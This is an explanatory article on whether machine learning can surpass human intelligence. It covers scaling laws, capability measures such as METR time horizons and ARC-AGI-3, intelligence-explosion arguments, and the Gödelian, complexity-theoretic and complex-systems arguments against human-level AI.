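# Whether machine learning can outgrow human intelligence, and the debate over an intelligence explosion

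## What do scaling and intelligence explosion mean?

Scaling, in machine learning, means improving a system by training a larger model on more data with more computation. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, very large rise in machine ability caused by AI systems helping to make better AI systems. Both ideas are part of a long-running dispute over whether machines can far exceed human intelligence and, if so, how quickly. Some researchers expect scaling, sped up by AI systems that do AI research, to produce machines far more intelligent than people. Others hold that such training cannot match the human mind, or that chips, data or good ideas will run short first.

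### How training works and what it costs

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set during training. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised the probability of the token that actually followed. This happens over trillions of tokens. The average error is called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. Developers then train the model further, especially in mathematics and coding, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from whether its attempts succeed.

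In machine learning, "compute" means computation, usually counted in floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The total for a training run is roughly the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would carry out about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A real run performs fewer, because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data.

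A scaling law is a regularity that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and plotting the results. Loss falls as a power of compute:

L = k · C⁻ᵅ

Here L is the loss, C the training compute, k a constant, and α a small positive number found by experiment. An OpenAI team measured the law for language models in 2020 and put α at about 0.05. With that value, cutting the loss by 10 per cent takes (1/0.9)²⁰, or about eight, times as much compute, and a second cut of 10 per cent takes eight times as much again. Later versions add a minimum loss that no model can go below, because text is partly unpredictable.

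Optimists and sceptics both appeal to this curve. It is smooth, so a company can predict a model's loss before paying to train it, and it is shallow, so each further gain requires a multiple of the resources used for the one before. But the law describes prediction error and does not predict which skills will appear at which loss, and no theorem guarantees that it holds beyond the range researchers have tested.

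AI companies use compute in several ways, and a shortage of one kind can hold up progress even when the others are plentiful. Training compute is used for the final run that produces a model. Experimental compute is used for the trials that help researchers design that run. Inference compute runs the finished model, for customers or for the company's own research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include all three in their model of AI progress in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their model, training compute raises the ability of the next AI system, while experimental and inference compute help to find better methods.

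Better methods matter as well as more chips. Algorithmic efficiency, which economists write as A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so if a new method reaches the same result with half the compute, A doubles. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the time needed to train a model to the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company that triples its compute and doubles its efficiency has six times the effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues concede that a single number for efficiency is a simplification, since a method's benefit can depend on the scale at which a company uses it.

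### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" which would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

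Good's argument assumes a machine that already outdoes everyone, so it gives no reason to expect one. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument also depends on repetition, with each system making a better one. Nothing in Good's premises fixes how large each improvement will be or how long it will take. Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's word "unquestionably" for this reason. Machines can keep designing better machines without an explosion if ideas become harder to find as the easy ones are used up, or if the process has to wait for a scarce input.

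Later writers tried to fill the gap. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of machine learning, imagined AI systems taking over the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the systems would then run twice as fast and need one year for the second doubling, half a year for the third, and so on, with infinitely many doublings within four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec showed that much weaker speed-ups could still produce infinitely many doublings in a finite time. From 2001 onwards Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems that contribute to making better AI systems. Ord uses it broadly, whether people still do nearly all the work or none of it. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson suggested that intelligent machines might bring a jump to faster economic growth, as the farming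 and industrial revolutions did. He disputed Yudkowsky's view that a single project might race ahead of everyone else.

### Measuring how able a model is

Any claim about a rise in ability needs a scale, and two have become standard. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act on a computer, then makes six attempts at each task. From the results METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

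p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h that chance is one half, and h is the model's time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours; the agent usually finishes them several times faster. The agent also cannot replace an employee for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it timed were new to the tasks, like a new hire, and the tasks have clear goals that a program can check. The horizon is also an average over uneven results. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

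In March 2025 the best model METR had measured, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. For the following winter, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task collection was running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged it to 228 tasks that January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this collection.

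In November 2026, METR published a new round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The measurements now include far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

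In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10 per cent. A plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the trend is more reliable than any single value on it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found that equal multiples of the horizon are not equally hard steps. For AI systems, tasks that take a person two minutes are nearly as difficult as tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A steady doubling may therefore hide real changes in the pace of progress.

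The research group Epoch AI built the other scale out of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models score close to 100 per cent, so no single one can follow progress for long. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets round this with a technique from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the link between them:

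expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope is how sharply scores rise with capability near that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for instance, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so a model with a capability of 150 should score 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores.

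The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places. When the index began, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. If that still held, the 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would mean just over three doublings, or a horizon of about 21 hours, but the conversion rate is too old to rely on.

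Epoch AI says that, in theory, a step from 160 to 170 on its index is as large as one from 130 to 140. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that it is not, because the spacing, as with IQ, comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. It also argues that the index tracks the tendency to score well on benchmarks. Epoch AI's own staff have found evidence of a gap between benchmark scores and useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily business. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

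### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of superhuman AI usually mix three claims. The first is that scaling, meaning more compute, more data and larger models, is enough to match people at intellectual work. The second is that machines can go far beyond human ability. The third is that AI improving AI makes the rise in ability explosive.

A person can accept any of these claims and reject another. Someone may think that scaling will stall short of human intelligence but that a method not yet invented will far surpass it. Someone else may expect machines to far surpass people after many decades of steady work, without an explosion, because each advance in AI research is harder than the last. Others may expect a limited explosion. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training code run faster, from broad ones, those needed for the messy tasks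 of the wider economy. They allow for the possibility of a feedback loop that rapidly improves the narrow capabilities while the broad ones lag behind.

Different evidence also bears on each claim. A proof that no machine could ever learn what people learn would count against scaling, and if it covered every possible method, it would also rule out machines surpassing people. Physical limits on computers affect how far machines could surpass people. An intelligence explosion depends on how much extra progress a better AI researcher brings. Good assumed more than he needed to, because the loop of self-improvement can start with a system that is good at AI research and mediocre at much else.

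### Automation, acceleration and singular growth

In a table of definitions, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several ideas that the term "recursive self-improvement" tends to blur. They call AI research automatable when AI systems can, on their own and at equal cost, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. Automation is companies' actual use of that ability, and it can lag behind because organisations change slowly or regulation requires people to stay involved.

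Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition, in which AI systems alone can keep progress speeding up, even if inputs from outside the loop, such as human labour and training compute, stop growing. Each gain in ability must make the next one arrive faster. If AI tools make a laboratory twice as productive and the gain stops there, progress runs at double speed but does not keep getting faster. Press reports drew a figure of about a twofold speed-up from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A speed-up of that size would be large, but Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself, though it was getting stronger.

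"Intelligence explosion" has a loose sense and a strict one. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it loosely, for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They concentrate on the software version, in which all the gains come from better algorithms, data and code on existing chips, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Ord calls this singular growth and shows that it requires the generation time, meaning the time for one trip round the loop, to shrink towards zero. Growth can be faster than any exponential without being singular. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with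 the phrase "technological singularity", expected this non-singular kind of growth and found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes a real quantity will reach infinity. Physical limits, or the time it takes to train a model, would stop the growth before the date at which the equation reaches infinity. Growth that levelled off after a millionfold gain would depart from the singular curve well before its end, but it would still be an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense if it took only months.

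## Can it be proved that machine learning will never match the human mind?

A valid proof that machine learning cannot match the human mind would settle the dispute over scaling, however many chips or how much data were available. Logicians, philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed several such proofs, but each depends on a premise that nobody has established.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

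In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel discovered a limit on formal systems. A formal system is a list of axioms plus mechanical rules for deriving further statements, so a computer could in principle print out everything it proves. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. His first incompleteness theorem shows that every consistent system strong enough to do simple arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved.

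Gödel found a way to write, in the language of arithmetic, a statement G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, because checking a proof is mechanical. The second result would contradict G, so a consistent system cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas applied this result to minds. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

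1. A machine that does mathematics is a physical version of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a statement G that the machine can never prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So no machine is equivalent to a human mathematician.

If Lucas were right, nobody could build a computer with all the mental abilities of a person, even in principle. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books from 1989 onwards. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), he also conjectured that the brain uses quantum mechanics to do things a computer cannot.

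The weak point is step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. She may well be sure of this for a short, familiar list of axioms, but Lucas needs her to know it about a machine equivalent to herself, one that proves everything she would ever accept. She has no list of that machine's rules, and she knows that she makes mistakes. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If the mathematician is such a system, she cannot establish that G is true any more than the machine can. Anyone who insists that she can is assuming that she is not a machine, which is what Lucas set out to prove.

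In the later version of his argument, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose concluded more cautiously that mathematicians do not find truths by a procedure they could know to be sound, as *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) recounts. Someone can accept this and still think that mathematicians follow an algorithm, either one too complicated for them to know or one that sometimes goes wrong. Penrose replies that mathematicians ought to be able to know all the procedures they use. Gödel's theorem does not support this, and people recognise faces every day without knowing how they do it.

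According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022), Alan Turing had already suggested that a machine could avoid Gödel's limit by giving up consistency. A mathematician who sometimes believes a false theorem and later corrects herself is not a consistent formal system, and Gödel's original theorem places no limit on a machine that is fallible in the same way. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) makes a related point by separating the choice of assumptions from the derivation of results. Lucas's argument treats a machine as only deriving results, but a machine could also choose its assumptions, with the same risk of choosing badly. Language models already resemble a machine of this kind, since they guess, make errors and revise.

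Gödel believed that human thought is superior to any machine, but he concluded from his theorem only that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are truths of arithmetic that no one can ever prove. Most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose unconvincing, although they disagree about where the mistake lies, according to the survey *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019).

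### The claim that learning takes too long

A more recent argument grants that the mind is a kind of computation but concludes that training could never find that computation in a realistic time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She has perfect, noise-free data and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

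The data are pairs of a situation s and something a person did in it, drawn from a probability distribution D. The situation is a string of n bits. Dr Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that meets this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of those that a person might show in situation s, so a random guess succeeds with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. So A only has to do slightly better than guessing, and Dr Ingenia only has to find such a program with some non-negligible probability. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. They made it this easy so that, if even this is too hard, the real task must be harder.

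To show that it is too hard, they connect it to a puzzle named Perfect-vs-Chance. In the puzzle, someone supplies samples of bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, meaning that no method solves it in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length).

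Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could feed it the samples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. They would run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best. If the best program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect predictor must exist. If it did not, then almost certainly none does. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. The whole argument is then:

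1. Building a human-like AI by machine learning means solving AI-by-Learning.
2. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. There is no fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance.
4. So there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning, and machine learning will not produce a human-like AI in any realistic time.

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a thinking machine is possible in principle, but conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to approximate human behaviour.

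The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the argument uses the letter D for two different things. D begins as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. If D is human behaviour, a method that learns it might still fail on the strings in the puzzle, so step 2 does not follow. If AI-by-Learning instead requires a method that works on every distribution that can be sampled efficiently, step 2 holds but step 1 is false. The result is then that no fast method learns everything, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

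Guerzhoy tests the proof on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same if "human-like AI" is replaced with "recognising ImageNet pictures", so the proof would make that task intractable too, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same reasoning would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Human behaviour, like photographs, has structure that a learner can exploit. Moves in recorded chess games obey the rules of chess, and sentences mostly obey grammar. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a logic puzzle hard because some puzzles in its family are hard, even though others are easy.

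To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it belongs with the cases that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy considers the argument that people can carry out algorithms, including cryptographic scrambling procedures, whose results no learner could predict from examples. But people do this with pen and paper, and if the written steps are in the data, the learning problem may become easier. The repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Image networks, for example, succeed partly because their design suits images. Perhaps nobody will find the right bias for general intelligence, but no theorem rules out finding it. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable.

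The theorem also concerns what happens as n grows without limit. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that the problem may be solvable for small n, and they attribute the apparent successes of current systems to loose testing. Because the theorem is about unlimited n, no test at a fixed size could refute it. But it also gives no size at which learning must start to fail, and the situations people face have a limited size. The theorem requires a learner to do only a little better than random guessing. Chatbots usually give sensible replies to questions, and a random string of characters almost never would be one.

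Step 3 also depends on an unproved assumption. Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The procedure built from Dr Ingenia's method uses random samples and has a small chance of error, so the theorem depends on the assumption that no fast randomised method solves every problem in NP. Most theorists believe this assumption, which implies that NP is different from P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

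In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a bolder assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle in NP, grows exponentially with the number of variables n. The new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, as Aaronson (2026) reports. For a puzzle with a million variables, leaving constants aside, the number of steps still has about 100,000 digits. Because the algorithm does not run in polynomial time, it does not show that P equals NP. That question is still open, so the refutation does not affect the van Rooij theorem. It does weaken the description of the required computation as astronomical. The theorem's own assumption implies only that the computation eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a standard way to derive larger figures.

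### The claim that no one can model a mind

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith take a different route in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025). They restate the argument in a paper of October 2026, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). It runs roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence is a product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
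2. A computer can only run algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model.
3. No one can construct a mathematical model good enough to reproduce the behaviour of a complex system.
4. So no computer will ever have human-level intelligence.

Complex systems, in the technical sense used here, change their own make-up, run on a steady supply of energy, depend on context and may respond very differently to tiny differences at the start. Landgrebe and Smith put most weight on a further property, non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chance. The average across all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins and loses equally often, and because 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9,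 their wealth shrinks by about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds the average player has 130 times the starting sum, and the typical player has about half of one per cent of it.

A language model learns from a sample of past data, and the mathematics of learning guarantees good performance on later data only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing and the guarantee never applies. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming this barrier would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of the calculus.

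Reviewers have disagreed about *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Saba (2022) called it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". The computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, rejected step 3. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, separates two meanings of "cannot". One is that no known mathematics can model a complex system, and the other is that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second but offer evidence for the first. They compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but they don't derive a contradiction as Turing did. To rule out new mathematics, they cite the opinions of famous physicists.

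Rapaport also doubts that a machine needs a perfect model of the world. People drive cars, hold conversations and plan their lives with partial and often mistaken ideas of it, so a machine might manage with the same.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in his *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, turns this point into a dilemma by asking whether people cope with complex systems such as hurricanes and stock markets. If they do, it is with the help of rough models, including computer models of hurricanes, so rough models are enough. If rough models are not enough, people do not cope either, and coping is no test of human-level intelligence.

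Simon also argues that a machine could have human-level intelligence without being a copy of a particular brain. Perhaps no one can model one particular hurricane well enough to predict to the minute when it will reach land, but meteorologists can still build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. Likewise, being unable to copy one person's brain would matter to someone who hoped to upload their own mind, but a builder of intelligent machines only needs some system with human-level intelligence. If the machine has to be complex itself, Simon adds, computers can already host systems with many of the features that Landgrebe and Smith list, and he gives the training of a neural network as one example.

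The argument from learning theory also has a gap. Landgrebe and Smith show that a trained model's performance is not guaranteed once the world changes. But a learner may still do well without a guarantee, and people have none either. They reply that the brain can respond suitably to new situations without any preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. This definition states what a machine would have to do, but the proof that no machine can do it still has to come from step 3.

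Landgrebe and Smith also attack the evidence that machines are succeeding. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, after an audit. Several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which inflates scores. The audit also found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 tasks that a strong model had often failed, including tests that rejected correct answers, which lowers scores. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests cannot prove their thesis. They predict that machines will do badly on tests built from new material, because machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training data. Later in October 2026, the month of their paper, a model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm that many theorists had believed could not exist and that no one had written down for it to memorise.

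### What the existence of the brain shows

The existence of human intelligence counts against all these arguments. The brain is a physical system that learned what it knows, starting from a structure shaped by evolution, without anyone first writing down a model of it. So matter can acquire human-level intelligence by a process that requires no theory of intelligence. Rapaport asks why an AI could not use language if people can, unless people have some mysterious vital power. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and claim no such power.

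The brain's intelligence does not by itself show, however, that a digital computer could be intelligent. The usual argument that it could relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, physicist David Deutsch's proposal that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system. If the proposal is correct and the brain is such a system, a computer could in principle simulate it to any desired accuracy.

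Landgrebe and Smith answer, correctly, that the principle is a conjecture. They add that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which no one can measure. This is a good objection to copying a given brain atom by atom, but it does little to rule out a machine that learns, because a child's brain learns without anyone measuring its particles. They also object that an exact simulation would follow only one path through an unpredictable world, but each person's life also follows a single path. Anyone who denies that a computer could ever do what the brain does has to claim, as Penrose does, that the brain uses a process no computer can carry out, and no one has found such a process.

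The existence of the brain shows that some learning process, in some physical system, reaches human intelligence. It is much weaker evidence for present methods, because it does not show that predicting text and practising on checkable problems is such a process, or what resources it would need. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's starting structure, and a child then learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model reads. A related theorem has a similar limit. It shows that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, provided it is large enough. As Landgrebe and Smith rightly point out, this means that a suitable network exists, not that training on finite data will find it.

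## What do people still learn better than scaled models?

Machines may learn too inefficiently to reach the human level in practice, even if no theorem rules it out. A child learns to talk from a few tens of millions of words, and an adult can pick up a new board game in ten minutes. Sceptics of scaling conclude that training adds skills without producing the ability to learn. François Chollet, a computer scientist who had argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion was implausible, stated this view most precisely. He also designed a test of the ability to learn, and every model failed its third version until the second half of 2026.

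### Skill and the ability to acquire it

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) criticised researchers for judging machines by their skill at particular tasks. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and probably could have learned much else. A machine may play well only because its makers programmed good play into it or supplied millions of games, which Chollet calls "buying" skill. With enough built-in knowledge or practice, a system can reach a high level at one task and still be unable to learn another.

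He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. In simplified form, each task that the system masters adds this much to its intelligence:

value of the task × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when test situations differ greatly from those met in practice. Suppose two systems start with 10 units of relevant knowledge each and reach the same skill at a game, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other 990. Dividing 1 by the sum of knowledge and experience gives the first a score of 1/20 and the second 1/1000. The first is therefore 50 times as intelligent with respect to that game, although a count of skills would rank them as equals.

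Chollet does not present this definition as the only correct one, and others have found it too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) treats efficiency as a flow and what a system has already learned as a stock. A model that has stopped learning has no efficiency at that moment, but it still has the intelligence it has already acquired. What a system has learned matters more to whether machines could surpass people, since a machine that outdid everyone at everything would be formidable however inefficiently it had learned. Inefficient learning supports the sceptics only if it prevents machines from acquiring some skills.

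### The ARC tests

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each task in its first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by making every enclosed area yellow. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and the rules use only ideas that people grasp very early in life, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. People need about 30 seconds for a task in the first version and 300 seconds for one in the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

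The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can use at most a few keys and a mouse click. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the player has to combine what they learned in earlier levels to solve the later ones. People can solve every game, usually within minutes.

Scores depend on both success and the number of actions a player takes. For each level, ARC Prize compares that number with the median among the people who finished it. *Schema* (2026) explains that credit falls quadratically above the median, so a player who takes twice as many actions earns a quarter of the credit. ARC Prize originally used the second-best human result as the standard. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it dropped this standard because one unlucky early choice could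 ruin a player's score.

Models began close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave the two models 0.43 and 0.18 per cent in May 2026, and in July GPT-5.6 reached 7.78 per cent. Then GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the set-up. In the standard set-up the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The alternative, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. The most recent results come from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

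| Player | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly objects that the widely repeated jump from 7.8 to 99.9 per cent compares two different tests. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. But the adapter only improves the model's memory of its own thinking. It gives the model no information about the games, and the human testers could remember their reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July that GPT-5.6 gained a great deal from the same change. Poor memory therefore explains part of what looked like weak reasoning.

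ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The weaker run in the standard set-up cost about $475 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. People are therefore still about 20 times cheaper, although the model usually takes fewer actions.

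A perfect score does not make a model as intelligent as a person in Chollet's sense. The benchmark counts actions in the game but not the computation between moves or everything the model read in training, and Chollet's formula would count that experience against the model. Practice on similar puzzles may also have helped. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a model, Gemini 3, that used the correct numbering of the ARC colours in its reasoning without being told it, which suggests that its training had included many earlier ARC tasks. The winners of the 2025 contest on the second version needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24 per cent. A year later the winning score was 91.25 per cent. A sceptic can attribute such scores to extensive training rather than intelligence. Success on the hidden games of the third version is harder to explain this way, because the designers tried to make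 each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different doubt, that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. This doubt applies to the machines' success as much as to their earlier failure.

### How much a child hears and a model reads

In 1995 the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who had recorded 42 American families at home, estimated that children hear between 13 million and 45 million words by the age of four, depending on the family. Later studies with all-day recorders point to about 12,000 words a day, which makes roughly 18 million by that age. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 11.7 trillion words at the usual three-quarters of a word per token. The ratio is:

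11.7 trillion / 18 million = 650,000

With Hart and Risley's figures it lies between 260,000 and 900,000. Some newer models have read more, including Alibaba's Qwen3, at 36 trillion tokens.

The ratio leaves out everything a child learns without words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerves, or around 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is more than the text used to train Llama 3.1. But blind children also learn to talk, so vision cannot explain most of the difference. A fairer objection to the ratio is that the model learns much more than a four-year-old does, including dozens of languages, organic chemistry and tax law.

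Researchers can remove that difference by training models on as many words as a child might hear. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, limits training text to 100 million words. In 2023, its first year, the winning model did slightly better on grammar tests than a Llama model trained on about two trillion tokens. Many teams tried presenting simple texts before difficult ones, as parents do, with little success. In 2024 the organisers found that entries that used more computation on the same words generally scored higher, so computing power can partly replace data. No entry beat the organisers' baseline in that year's contest for models trained on both pictures and text.

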